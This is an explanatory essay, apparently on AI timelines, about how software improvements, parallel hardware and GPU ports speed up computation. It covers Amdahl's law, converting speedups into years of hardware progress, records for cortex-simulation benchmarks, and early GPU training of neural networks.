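# How better software, parallel computing and GPU ports speed up AI systems, and what this implies for timelines

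## What speed means for an AI system

In May 2018, a computer model of one square millimetre of brain cortex running on SpiNNaker was about 20 times slower than the living tissue (van Albada, Rowley and colleagues, 2018, *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker...*). SpiNNaker is a machine that simulates networks of neurons using large numbers of small processors. By September 2019, the same model ran in real time on the same type of chip, so ten seconds of brain activity took ten seconds to compute (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019, *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, preprint). Rhodes and colleagues had reorganised the program and used about three times as many processor cores.

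An AI system is a program running on chips, so its speed depends on the program, the number of chips, and how good each chip is. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a rewritten program can be ready within months and runs on chips that people already own. A forecast of AI progress that tracks only chips will miss these speedups. How much a speedup should change the forecast depends on what became faster, because "speed" covers several quantities that do not change together.

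### Clock rate, latency, throughput and cost

A chip's clock rate is how many times per second the signal that paces its circuits ticks. A modern GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most large AI models) ticks about a billion times a second, or 1 gigahertz. Latency is the time one result takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of results a system produces per second across all the jobs it runs at once.

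An AI system's throughput can rise greatly while its latency stays the same. In a made-up example, a GPU rents for $3.60 an hour and needs 20 milliseconds to produce the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of a language model's answer. With one user, it produces 50 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost $20. If it handles 100 users in the same 20 milliseconds, each user still gets 50 tokens a second, so latency is unchanged, but throughput rises to 5,000 tokens a second and the cost of a million tokens falls to 20 cents.

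Cost per task, the money it takes to complete one piece of work, is often the easiest of these quantities to observe because companies publish prices, but it is the hardest to interpret. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared the prices of running language models on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) over time, and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Better algorithms, better hardware and economic forces all contributed to that fall, and a lower price does not necessarily mean a faster answer.

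Effective speed here means how fast a system completes a fixed task at a fixed quality, regardless of the clock rate of its chips. Most claims about "fast" AI are about effective speed.

### Why a gigahertz clock does not mean gigahertz thought

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) argues against using a GPU's clock speed to compare how fast AI systems and humans think, by tracing what a GPU does between one token and the next. Some people conclude that AI systems think many orders of magnitude faster than humans because a GPU's clock ticks a billion times a second, while synapses, the junctions between neurons, typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second.

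A 1 gigahertz clock ticks once per nanosecond, which is too short for a GPU to complete anything useful. On Nvidia's A100 chip, an access to the nearest cache (small, fast memory on the chip) takes about 30 ticks, and an access to the next level takes 200 to 350. Because of these delays and the overhead of starting a job, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds. A multiplication large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must run in sequence. That makes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, per token, which is about 28 million ticks at the A100's clock rate of 1.41 gigahertz.

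The resulting limit of 50 tokens a second applies to sequential tokens, each of which depends on all the tokens before it. The same GPU can work on many other requests during those 20 milliseconds. According to Erdil, that ability depends on the chip's arithmetic capacity in FLOP per second (a FLOP is one floating-point operation, the usual unit of computation) and little on its clock speed.

The estimate of 20 milliseconds, however, is closer to an economic choice than a physical limit. It assumes 100 microseconds per multiplication, which applies only if the operator wants to make good use of the chip. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same chain of 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 sequential tokens a second. But a large multiplication has to be split over many chips to finish that quickly, and fetching the model's weights from memory also limits the speed.

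Erdil also made the stronger claim, based on throughput, that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. The brain performs an estimated equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as one Nvidia H100 GPU, while a leading model used perhaps 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP to produce one token. By these estimates, a brain has enough computing capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second.

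The main reply in the comments under the post was that people care about how fast a system solves a problem, not how many operations it performs. The commenter argued that wherever AI could do a task at all, it did so far faster than a human. Erdil answered that "far faster" covers enormous differences. A person typing quickly writes perhaps one word a second and a language model about 20, whereas computers beat people at multiplying large numbers by a factor of ten billion or more. He added that speed trades off against quality, because a model with fewer layers answers sooner but worse. As a counterexample to the commenter's claim, he said that chess programs on consumer hardware in 1997 needed orders of magnitude more time than the best humans to play at their level.

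The commenter seems right about how to compare speeds. Comparing thinking speeds makes sense only for tasks that both parties can do, and the comparison should use the time each takes to reach a finished result of equal quality. Erdil's own factor of 20 for writing is also hard to reconcile with his claim that models were not faster in any meaningful sense. His argument against the clock-rate comparison still holds, though, because 20 is far below a million.

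Another commenter, an engineer working on chips for running AI models, objected that the limit applies to GPUs, not to silicon in general. One could build a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in the network, as the brain does, and run them all in parallel. The engineer calculated that a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100 and could run one to two million times faster than a brain. Erdil doubted this, because signals cannot cross a huge chip faster than light and later layers must wait for earlier ones. The engineer proposed spreading the circuits over some 10,000 chips with optical links, but conceded that nobody would build the machine soon, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon.

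### Where a faster result comes from

Leaving newer chips aside, there are three ways to speed up a computation, and they affect latency, throughput and cost differently.

| Source of gain | Latency | Throughput | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer operations for the same result | Falls if the removed operations had to run in sequence | Rises | Falls |
| Better use of each chip | Falls if the chip waits less; can rise with larger batches | Rises | Falls |
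| More chips at once | Falls up to a limit | Rises roughly with the number of chips, if the jobs are independent | Stays the same at best |

A program needs fewer operations when a programmer finds a better algorithm, or when a smaller neural network matches the quality of a larger one. The effect on latency depends on which operations are removed. Halving the number of layers in Erdil's example would cut the number of sequential multiplications from 200 to 100 and halve the time per token. Making every layer narrower would still leave 200 sequential multiplications, and once each takes close to its minimum of 4.5 microseconds, narrowing the layers further saves money but hardly any time.

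Better software can speed up an AI system by using more of a chip's peak arithmetic rate. Utilisation is the share of that rate that goes to useful work. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, cited a range of 20% to 70% for training neural networks. Better scheduling can therefore speed up a program at 20% utilisation by at most a factor of 5, and one at 70% by at most 1.4. Programmers can also raise the peak rate by storing numbers with fewer digits. In Epoch AI's data, 16-bit numbers gave on average about 8 times the peak performance of 32-bit numbers on the same GPU, and 8-bit integers about 13 times. These gains come only partly from software, because they need circuits that chip designers added for the purpose.

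Some ways of using more of a chip's capacity make individual users wait longer. Batching, which means processing many requests together, raises throughput and cuts cost, but a request may have to wait for the batch to fill, and a large batch takes longer to process. Other changes shorten the wait without reducing the amount of work. Erdil mentions a variant of the usual language-model design that computes two parts of each layer in parallel, which roughly halves the number of sequential steps with about the same amount of arithmetic.

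Adding chips is the simplest way to gain throughput. A company with twice as many identical servers can answer twice as many unrelated questions, with the same cost and delay per question. Shortening a single job is harder and usually more expensive. Van Albada and colleagues also ran the cortex model on a conventional computing cluster, where it used the least energy when running 4.6 times slower than real time. Using more processors brought it to about 3 times slower than real time but took more energy, and adding processors beyond that did not make it faster.

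### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the classic account of why they stop. Let a job take time T on one machine, and let p be the share of that time spent on work that can run in parallel. The remaining share, 1 − p, has to run in sequence. With n machines, the sequential part still takes (1 − p)T, while the parallel part shrinks to pT/n. Speed-up is the old time divided by the new time, so T cancels out:

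S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

As n grows, p/n goes to zero and the speedup S approaches 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, the sequential part is 5% of the job, so the speedup can't exceed 20 however many machines are used. Twenty machines give a speedup of 10.3, and 1,000 machines give 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or 19.6. The extra 980 machines less than double the speed, but the job now uses 51 times as much machine time as it would on a single machine, because 1,000 machines each run for 1/19.6 of the time.

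Even a much smaller sequential share limits the speed-up to far less than the number of processors in a modern cluster. Hill and Marty's *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* reports that when 99% of the work is parallel, 256 processors give a speed-up of 72 times and 1,024 give 91 times.

Amdahl (1967) used this reasoning in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* to argue for single fast processors over parallel machines. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he put the sequential share of real programs at about 40% of instructions, thought programmers might halve it, and doubted they would ever cut it by two-thirds. Halving it limits the speed-up to 5 and cutting it by two-thirds gives a limit of 7.5, which is roughly where his predicted maximum of five to seven comes from.

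The formula has held up much better than the prediction. Google's language model PaLM trained on 6,144 chips, which would make no sense if parallel computing could speed up work at most sevenfold. For n chips to deliver even half of their combined speed, the sequential share must be no larger than about 1/n, which for 6,144 chips means 0.016% of the work. Neural networks consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which split well, and this is a big part of why AI could grow by adding chips. To some extent it had to grow that way, because individual processors stopped getting faster at the old rate. Almost ten years after their first article, Hill and Marty estimated in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* that a single processor core was about 20 times slower than it would have been if speeds had kept doubling every 18 months since 2003.

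Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, which computer scientists call strong scaling. If the job grows with the machine, the speedup can be much larger. A job that spends 5% of its time on sequential work while running on 1,000 machines would take about 950 times as long on one machine (0.05 + 0.95 × 1,000). Extra chips can therefore help a lot with making a model bigger while doing little to make the same model answer sooner.

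Amdahl's law also applies to any improvement that speeds up only part of a program. If programmers move 99% of a program's running time to a GPU and make that part 100 times faster, the whole program becomes about 50 times faster, because the untouched 1% now takes up about half of the remaining time. The share p depends on the program, and programmers can change it, so the law limits how much extra machines can speed up a given program but not how fast a better program could be.

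### Turning a speed gain into years of hardware progress

A factor of 20 means little to someone who does not know how fast chips improve. A hardware-equivalent gain gives it a scale: it is the factor by which hardware would have had to improve to give the same result with the old software. If hardware price-performance (the computing power that a dollar buys) doubles every D years, then after t years it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to a gain of k and solving for t gives

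t = D × log2(k)

where log2(k) is the number of doublings in k. On the dashboard Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which is one doubling every 1.7 years. A gain of k = 20 equals 4.3 doublings and is therefore worth about 7.3 years of hardware progress. This is not the same as powerful AI arriving 7.3 years earlier, since that date depends on much besides the price of computation.

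The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years, so the same factor of 20 would take about 6 to 10 years. Price-performance also grew very unevenly, rising only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the slow rate, a factor of 20 would take 51 years, and at the fast rate a little over 4. These figures use the peak performance on the chips' specification sheets, and the actual gain on a particular program can differ a lot.

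Price-performance is a natural basis for converting gains in cost and throughput into years of hardware progress, but using it for latency is doubtful. Chips that do more arithmetic per dollar do not finish a single chain of steps faster by the same factor. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, doubled only about every 4 years in Epoch AI's 2023 data. Where bandwidth limits latency, a 20-fold speedup would equal about 17 years of hardware progress at that pace.

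Epoch AI made this kind of conversion in 2023. It equated the average gains from lower-precision numbers, about 5 to 18 times, with 3 to 9 years of hardware progress, assuming that peak performance doubles every 2.3 years. The formula above gives 5.3 to 9.6 years for the same gains, so these equivalents are approximate.

The choice of baseline causes more trouble. The real-time cortex simulation was 20 times faster than the earlier SpiNNaker version, but Rhodes and colleagues also noted that the best published result on a conventional cluster was only 3 times slower than real time, and the best on a GPU only 2 times slower. At Epoch AI's current rate, the same result equals 7.3, 2.7 or 1.7 years of hardware progress, depending on the baseline. A slow baseline inflates the gain, and first versions of programs are often slow because nobody has yet tried to make them fast. A speedup measured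 on one task also may not carry over to another. A change that makes matrix multiplication 8 times faster does much less for a program that spends half its time waiting for data.

Finally, the two results have to be equally good. Van Albada and colleagues warned that "a highly inaccurate solution can be obtained arbitrarily fast", and they checked the statistics of the simulated neurons' activity against a more precise reference before comparing running times. Rhodes and colleagues made a similar check. To keep up with real time, their program discarded some signals between neurons when too many arrived at once, and it processed 0.76% fewer signals than the reference simulation. The firing patterns still matched closely, so the speed-up is valid. This check is harder for a language model, because a faster version can match the original on its developers' benchmarks but do worse on untested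 tasks.

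## Simulating brain tissue: from slower than real time to twenty times faster

The cortex model that SpiNNaker sped up 20-fold is called the Potjans-Diesmann model, after the two researchers who published it in 2014. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Earlier models of this kind left out many neurons or connections to save computing time, and it was unclear how much that distorted their behaviour. The Potjans-Diesmann model kept all of them, but at first a computer needed several minutes to simulate one second of activity.

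Research groups have since competed to run it faster on ordinary processors, GPUs and specially designed machines. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2026), a review written largely by the competitors, collects the results up to 2023. The groups report a real-time factor, which is wall-clock time divided by simulated time. A factor of 20 means one second of brain activity takes 20 seconds to compute, and a factor of 0.05 means the simulation runs 20 times faster than real time.

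Neuroscientists want simulations that run much faster than real time because learning and development take hours or days. Running many simulations in parallel is often no substitute, because researchers need the result of one run to decide what to try next. Senk and colleagues suggest 100 times faster than real time as the next goal.

### What the computer does in each step

The model's neurons are very simple. Each has a voltage V, which input current pushes up and which otherwise leaks back towards a resting level E:

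τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R × I

Here τ is 10 milliseconds, R is the resistance of the cell membrane, and I is the current from the synapses. Each arriving spike makes I jump by the strength of the synapse, and the current then decays within about half a millisecond. When V reaches −50 millivolts, the neuron fires its own spike, and V returns to −65 millivolts and stays there for 2 milliseconds. Between spikes the equations have an exact solution, so updating a neuron from one step to the next takes a few multiplications and additions.

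The simulation in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each divided into four phases. In the update phase, every processor computes the new voltages of its own neurons and notes which of them fired. In the second phase, it collects these spikes into a compact list. In the communication phase, the processors exchange their lists. In the delivery phase, each processor looks up which of its neurons should receive each spike and adds the synapse's strength to that neuron's buffer, in the slot for the spike's arrival time.

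One simulated second takes 10,000 steps, or about 770 million neuron updates. A neuron fires on average 3.2 times a second and sends each spike to about 3,880 others, so there are about 960 million deliveries. The two numbers are similar, but deliveries usually take much longer. A program can update neurons in the order in which they are stored, so the processor can fetch their data in advance. The targets of a spike are scattered across memory because the model connects neurons at random. A delivery requires only one addition, and the processor spends most of the time waiting for data.

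Measurements on two very different machines agree with this. In the simulation by Schöfmann and colleagues, delivery took the most time of the four phases and updating took the least. On SpiNNaker, Rhodes and colleagues found that updating a neuron took 1.05 microseconds (210 ticks of the chip's 200 megahertz clock), while processing a spike with just one target took 3.55 microseconds (710 ticks).

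More detailed neuron models would change this balance. They divide a neuron into many compartments or track the channels through which ions cross its membrane, so each update takes far more arithmetic. For a rough estimate, van Albada and colleagues assumed that SpiNNaker spends 10% of its time on updates and 90% on synapses. If a detailed neuron took 100 times as much work to update, the simulation would become about 11 times slower, and updates would take 92% of the time. Even instant spike delivery would then speed it up by only 9%. Much of the progress on the Potjans-Diesmann model came from moving spikes more efficiently, which would do little to speed up a simulation of detailed neurons.

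### The records

NEST is a simulator for ordinary processors (CPUs), and GeNN is one for GPUs. CsNN and neuroAIx run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. The latest record, from October 2026, uses IPUs, AI chips from Graphcore. The table combines this record, by Schöfmann and colleagues, with figures from Senk and colleagues.

| Year | System | Hardware | Real-time factor | Energy per delivered spike (microjoules) |
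|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | NEST | 12 computers with 2 CPUs each | 2.465 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | GeNN | 1 GPU | 1.838 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 12 boards | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2021 | GeNN | 1 GPU | 0.7 | – |
| 2022 | NEST | 2 computers with 2 CPUs each | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | CsNN | 345 FPGAs | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | GeNN | 1 GPU | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx | 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 0.048 |
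| 2026 | Schöfmann and colleagues | 4 IPUs | 0.044 | 0.013 |

The real-time factor fell 400-fold from SpiNNaker's first result to neuroAIx, but that first result is a slow baseline. Compared with GeNN's result from the same year as SpiNNaker's first, neuroAIx was 37 times faster and the IPUs are 42 times faster.

Between 2018 and 2023, the best real-time factor halved about once a year. At that rate, simulations would have become at least another 8 times faster by late 2026, but the new record is only 11% faster than neuroAIx. Relatively few groups compete for these records, so a single new design, or the lack of one, can change the trend a lot.

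The IPU system does improve on neuroAIx in ways the real-time factor doesn't capture. Schöfmann and colleagues note that FPGA systems often need their circuits redesigned to run a different neuron model or network, whereas changing the model on IPUs only requires recompiling some code, which takes seconds. The IPUs also used 3.6 times less energy per delivered spike, although this comparison somewhat favors them because the neuroAIx figure covers the whole board, including external memory, while the IPU figure covers only the chips.

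The real-time factor also leaves out the time needed to set up the network. On the IPUs, building the lookup table for the spikes takes about 130 seconds and compiling the program another 4. Simulating 15 minutes of brain activity takes about 40 seconds, so for a single run the setup takes more than three times as long as the simulation. Simulating a day takes about an hour, so there the setup adds little. Users can also save the compiled program and reuse it, for example with a different simulation length.

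A simulator can also pass the benchmark's accuracy tests without simulating everything a neuroscientist might want. The tests compare statistics such as how often neurons fire and how strongly their activity is correlated. According to Senk and colleagues, replacing the strengths of all synapses between two groups of neurons with their average doesn't change the correlations. A program can also generate the connections from random numbers whenever it needs them, as CsNN does, instead of storing them. Both shortcuts save a lot of memory traffic, but a simulation of learning needs a separate, changeable strength for each synapse. NEST and the IPU system store every synapse individually.

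### Twenty times faster on the same chips

SpiNNaker's designers intended it to run in real time for networks with steps of 1 millisecond and about 1,000 synapses per neuron. The Potjans-Diesmann model needs steps ten times shorter and has more synapses, which van Albada and colleagues rounded to 10,000 per neuron to estimate the slowdown. They assumed that a network of the intended type uses all 200,000 of a core's clock ticks per millisecond, 20,000 to update neurons and 180,000 to process synapses. With the shorter steps, the updates take 200,000 ticks per simulated millisecond, and with ten times the synapses, the synaptic work takes 1.8 million. The total of 2 million is ten times what the core can do in real time. In practice there were further overheads, and the simulation ran reliably only when slowed to a twentieth of real time.

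The software could not reduce the load on each core by spreading the neurons over more cores. Using more chips makes the routing tables longer (the lists that determine where a chip forwards each spike), and with fewer than 80 neurons per core they no longer fitted into the hardware. Rhodes and colleagues add that smaller groups of neurons would have helped little anyway. A core with half as many neurons still receives almost as many spikes, and processing incoming spikes was most of its work.

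Rhodes and colleagues therefore assigned different types of work to different cores. Previously, a single core updated its neurons and processed every spike that arrived for them. In the new version, a group of cores on the same chip handles 64 neurons. One core updates the neurons, one processes incoming spikes from inhibitory neurons (which make their targets less likely to fire), and two share the spikes from excitatory neurons, which are about twice as numerous. If the simulation uses random background input, a fifth core generates it.

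This division also reduced the number of messages between cores. The old program sent background input as individual spikes, and a core could receive over 300 of them in one step. The new one passes this input through the chip's shared memory. The old program also needed extra cores to hold back spikes with long delays, because its buffers covered only 1.6 milliseconds. Cores that deal only with synapses have room for buffers of 25.5 milliseconds, so the extra cores were no longer necessary. The program searches a table for every incoming spike, and Rhodes and colleagues shortened this table from more than 1,000 entries to four. They simplified the search further by relying on this model having only one set of connections between any two groups of neurons, so part of the gain would not carry over to networks with more than one.

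Processing an individual spike became only about 1.4 times faster. Most of the 20-fold gain came from giving each core fewer spikes to process.

The task also became slightly easier. In the original model, many neurons start above their firing threshold, which causes over 4,000 spikes in the first step, compared with about 25 in a typical later step. Rhodes and colleagues chose starting values that avoid most of this burst and leave the later activity unchanged. Their program also dropped spikes to keep up with real time. With constant background current, it lost 2.98% of all deliveries this way, about four times the loss with random background input. Both SpiNNaker entries in the table use the constant-current version.

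SpiNNaker's two entries in the table also differ in the number of boards, which rose from 6 to 12. Per board, the gain was therefore only 10-fold. But boards are a crude unit here, because SpiNNaker's software allocates them in fixed blocks, and the new version needed only 6.6 of the 12 boards. Counting the hardware that each version used gives somewhat different results:

| Unit | 2018 | 2019 (constant background current) | Speed gain per unit |
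|---|---|---|---|
| Boards allocated | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Chips in use | 217 | 318 | 14 |
| Cores in use | 1,934 | 4,840 | 8 |

Energy use, which reflects both how much hardware ran and for how long, fell by a factor of 7. By any of these measures, most of the 20-fold gain came from better software and a smaller part from additional hardware. But the gain from hardware also depended on the new software, because the old program could not have used the additional cores.

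### How much of the progress was software?

The split between software and hardware gains is fairly clear for SpiNNaker, since the chips did not change. Senk and colleagues write that it is unclear for NEST and GeNN, because each new result used both a newer version of the program and a newer chip.

Schöfmann and colleagues make the stronger claim that the gains on CPUs, GPUs and SpiNNaker largely follow improvements in hardware. They base this on Senk and colleagues' comparison of real-time factors with process nodes. A process node is the label, in nanometres, for a generation of chip manufacturing. Halving the size of a chip's structures allows four times as many transistors on the same area. If a program can use them all in parallel, it should run four times faster, so the real-time factor should fall with the square of the process node. The results for CPUs and GPUs are close to this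 prediction.

The claim is wrong for SpiNNaker. Both of its results come from the same 130-nanometre chips, so hardware improvements cannot explain the 20-fold difference between them. Senk and colleagues themselves attribute the difference to software and say that SpiNNaker departs from the trend.

One can also test the rule on NEST and GeNN separately, using the process nodes that Senk and colleagues list:

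| Comparison | Process node (nm) | Gain predicted by the rule | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEST, 2018 to 2022 | 22 to 7 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| GeNN, 2018 to 2021 | 12 to 12 | 1 | 2.6 |
| GeNN, 2021 to 2023 | 12 to 5 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| GeNN, 2018 to 2023 | 12 to 5 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

The rule works well for GeNN over the whole five years but fails for each part of that period. GeNN became 2.6 times faster on the same process node, partly because of a different GPU and perhaps partly because of its new software. NEST gained less than half of what the rule predicts, but it did so on a sixth as many computers, with slightly fewer cores in total (256 instead of 288). "Largely follows hardware" thus seems a fair description of the long-run trend on CPUs and GPUs, but we can't tell from it what share of the gain would have remained with the old software.

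The rule also depends on programmers adapting their software. More transistors help only if the program keeps them all busy, and NEST's developers had to change how the program allocates memory and reduce the number of points at which parallel threads wait for each other. Even if gains follow hardware closely, an unchanged program might have gained much less.

The FPGA results fit neither category well, because reconfigured circuits are in a sense both software and hardware. CsNN and neuroAIx both use 28-nanometre chips, yet neuroAIx is five times faster with a tenth as many of them, so the gain did not require a new generation of chips. Its developers designed circuits that read synapses directly from memory without going through a processor core, and they added long-distance links so that spikes need fewer hops between chips.

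A proper test would run both the old and the new program on both the old and the new machine. This is difficult because, as Senk and colleagues report, versions of NEST from only a few years ago are hard to run on recent hardware. Published results also differ in their settings. For instance, the 2018 NEST runs recorded every spike, while the 2022 runs recorded none, which saves some work.

Researchers at Jülich Research Centre in Germany used a tool meant to make speed tests of NEST reproducible, but in several cases they got significantly different results from supposedly identical specifications, according to *Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, 2026). The tool left each researcher to set up the software environment, and it sometimes took months to find the small differences in configuration responsible. Such problems are a reason to be sceptical of small differences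 between published speeds, such as the 11% between neuroAIx and the IPUs, but they are too small to explain a 20-fold gain.

### Where extra hardware stops helping

A GPU runs kernels, small programs that the computer's main processor starts one after another. GeNN starts four kernels in every step of the Potjans-Diesmann model, and according to Senk and colleagues, each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds. Starting all four therefore takes at least 10 microseconds, and each step represents 100 microseconds of brain activity, so the real-time factor cannot fall much below 0.1 even if the GPU calculates instantly.

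GeNN's best result of 0.27 means that a step takes 27 microseconds. If starting a kernel on that GPU takes 2.5 microseconds, as it does on an older machine, infinitely fast arithmetic would make GeNN only 2.7 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, with the kernel starts as the part that cannot run in parallel. The limit applies more to the current program than to GPUs in general, because it would drop to 0.05 if programmers found a way to do the same work with two kernels.

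Clusters of ordinary computers have a similar problem with their networks. To run 100 times faster than real time, a simulator has to finish each step in 1 microsecond. A message takes 5 microseconds over an older InfiniBand network, a common type in supercomputers, and about 0.5 over a modern one. Even the modern network would use half of each step before any processor could start work on the spikes.

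Communication overhead is already noticeable at lower speeds. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) showed that NEST can run the full model faster than real time on a single conventional computer. Senk and colleagues list real-time factors for this work of 0.67 on one computer and 0.53 on two. Doubling the hardware made the simulation 1.26 times as fast and raised the energy per delivered spike by 45%.

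The simulation ran slower on eight IPUs than on four. On four chips it ran 22.7 times faster than real time, or 4.4 microseconds per step. On eight it reached at most 15.6 times, or 6.4 microseconds per step. Amdahl's law in its basic form cannot account for this slowdown, because it assumes that coordinating additional processors takes no extra time.

The design of the IPU explains both its speed and this limit. Each IPU has 1,472 cores, and each core has 624 kilobytes of its own fast memory and can read any location in it in six clock cycles. This suits the scattered memory access of spike delivery very well. The model just fits into the memory of four IPUs. Using eight halves the work per core, but the calculation was already a small part of each step, and spikes have to travel between more chips. Schöfmann and colleagues could not try fewer than four chips, so chips with more memory might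 be even faster.

The work is also spread very thinly across the four IPUs, which run 35,328 threads in parallel. In an average step, each thread has only 2.7 synapses to process, but the busiest has about 18 because spikes arrive irregularly. All cores have to wait for the slowest, so the busiest thread determines the simulation's speed.

To reduce this overhead, Schöfmann and colleagues arranged the cores in a grid. A core's row determines which neurons it receives spikes from, and its column determines which neurons it delivers them to, so it doesn't have to search through all the spikes in the network. Using more rows leaves fewer spikes for each thread to look up but spreads the synapses less evenly across threads. The simulation ran fastest with 16 rows. The arrangement doesn't rely on special features of the IPU, so programmers could try it on other chips with a lot of local memory.

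Electronic circuits can run much faster than real neurons. BrainScaleS, a machine from Heidelberg, represents each neuron by an analogue circuit whose voltage behaves like the neuron's, and it runs 10,000 times faster than real time. But it has only 43 million synapses, about a seventh of what the Potjans-Diesmann model needs, so its developers had to shrink the model. Senk and colleagues therefore leave BrainScaleS out of their comparison. They think conventional CPUs and GPUs would struggle to run the model ten times faster than real time without major progress in algorithms, but they find a hundred times faster plausible for FPGAs or SpiNNaker-like designs made with newer manufacturing processes.

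### From a square millimetre to a whole cortex

These records are all for one square millimetre of cortex, and larger simulations are much slower. In 2018, van Albada and colleagues wrote that supercomputers needed tens of minutes to simulate one second of a brain-scale network. In 2025, a simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran up to 32 times slower than real time. Researchers plan to simulate 20 billion neurons, roughly as many as in the human cortex, on JUPITER, a new supercomputer in Jülich, Germany.

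Twenty billion neurons is about 260,000 times the number in the Potjans-Diesmann model. The IPU program stores each synapse in 7 bytes, or 2.1 gigabytes for the whole model, so 20 billion neurons with the same number of synapses each would need about 540 terabytes. The true figure would be higher, because the model leaves out connections from other parts of the brain, which make up about half of a neuron's synapses. At four IPUs for every 77,169 neurons, the simulation would take more than a million chips, and exchanging spikes between them would probably slow it down considerably. Schöfmann and colleagues say that even the next larger benchmark models, which have at least ten times as many neurons as the Potjans-Diesmann model, are hard to fit into this type of memory.

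So the record for a square millimetre is a poor guide to how fast a whole-brain simulation could run. More hardware lets researchers simulate more tissue, but it does not reduce the time needed to compute each simulated second. Methods that work for a small network, such as keeping every synapse next to a processor, are much more expensive for a large one.

Computing speed is also probably not the main obstacle to brain emulation, meaning a simulation that reproduces how a particular brain works. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that the bottleneck is data, not hardware or algorithms. In the Potjans-Diesmann model, for example, the probability of a connection between two types of neuron comes from a survey of anatomical and physiological studies, using data from rats and cats, but the connections between individual neurons and the strengths of the synapses are drawn at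 random. On average, the simulated neurons fire much like those in real cortex, which is enough for a benchmark and for many questions in neuroscience. But the model is not a copy of any animal's brain and contains nothing that an animal has learned.

Running this model 42 times faster makes it quicker to test hypotheses about how cortex works, but does not provide the missing measurements. If the report is right, faster simulators do little to bring forward the first emulation of a brain. They matter more for how fast an emulation could run once the data exist, since computing power would build up during a long wait for data, creating a hardware overhang.

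## Moving neural networks from CPUs to GPUs

Between 2009 and 2013, several research groups ported neural network training from CPUs to GPUs, meaning they rewrote their programs to run on a different kind of processor. Some reported speed-ups of 40 to 70 times. The GPUs were graphics cards like those in ordinary desktop computers.

### Why neural networks suit GPUs

CPU designers try to finish a single chain of instructions as quickly as possible. They use much of the chip for caches and for circuits that predict the next instruction, which leaves room for only a few cores. GPU designers originally focused on rendering images, where the pixels do not depend on each other and one can be ready slightly later than another. They therefore gave up speed on any single chain of instructions and filled the chip with simple arithmetic units. When one group of threads has to wait for data from memory,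 the GPU works on another group.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, compared one chip of each kind:

| | Intel Core i7-960 (CPU) | Nvidia GTX 280 (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 4 | 30, with 8 arithmetic units each |
| Clock rate | 3.2 gigahertz | 1.3 gigahertz |
| Peak arithmetic rate (billion FLOP per second) | 102 | 311 to 933 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 32 | 141 |
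| Fast memory on the chip | 8 megabytes, shared by all cores | 16 kilobytes per core |

The GPU reaches the higher of its two arithmetic rates only with certain combinations of operations.

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which suits this design well. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, including the result. For n = 1,000, that is almost 700 operations per number, so the chip can fetch a block of numbers once and use it many times. It can also work on all entries of the result at the same time. Its memory reads follow a regular order, unlike the scattered spike deliveries in the cortex simulations.

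A graphics card has its own memory, however, and copying data to and from it can take longer than the calculation. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reported that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices on a GTX 280 took about 20 milliseconds, and that arithmetic accounted for only 0.5% of that time. That share must be too low, since the 2 billion operations take at least 2 milliseconds, or about 10% of the total, even at the card's peak rate. But copying probably did take most of the time. Their training program therefore keeps the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) in the GPU's memory throughout and copies the training examples over in large chunks.

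### The first ports

Raina and colleagues worked on deep belief networks, an early type of neural network that learns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Earlier studies had used networks with a few million weights. With the GPU, Raina and colleagues could train one with 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. They also measured how long a single layer took to process a million examples:

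| Weights in the layer (millions) | Two CPU cores (seconds) | GPU (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 |
| 4.2 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 |
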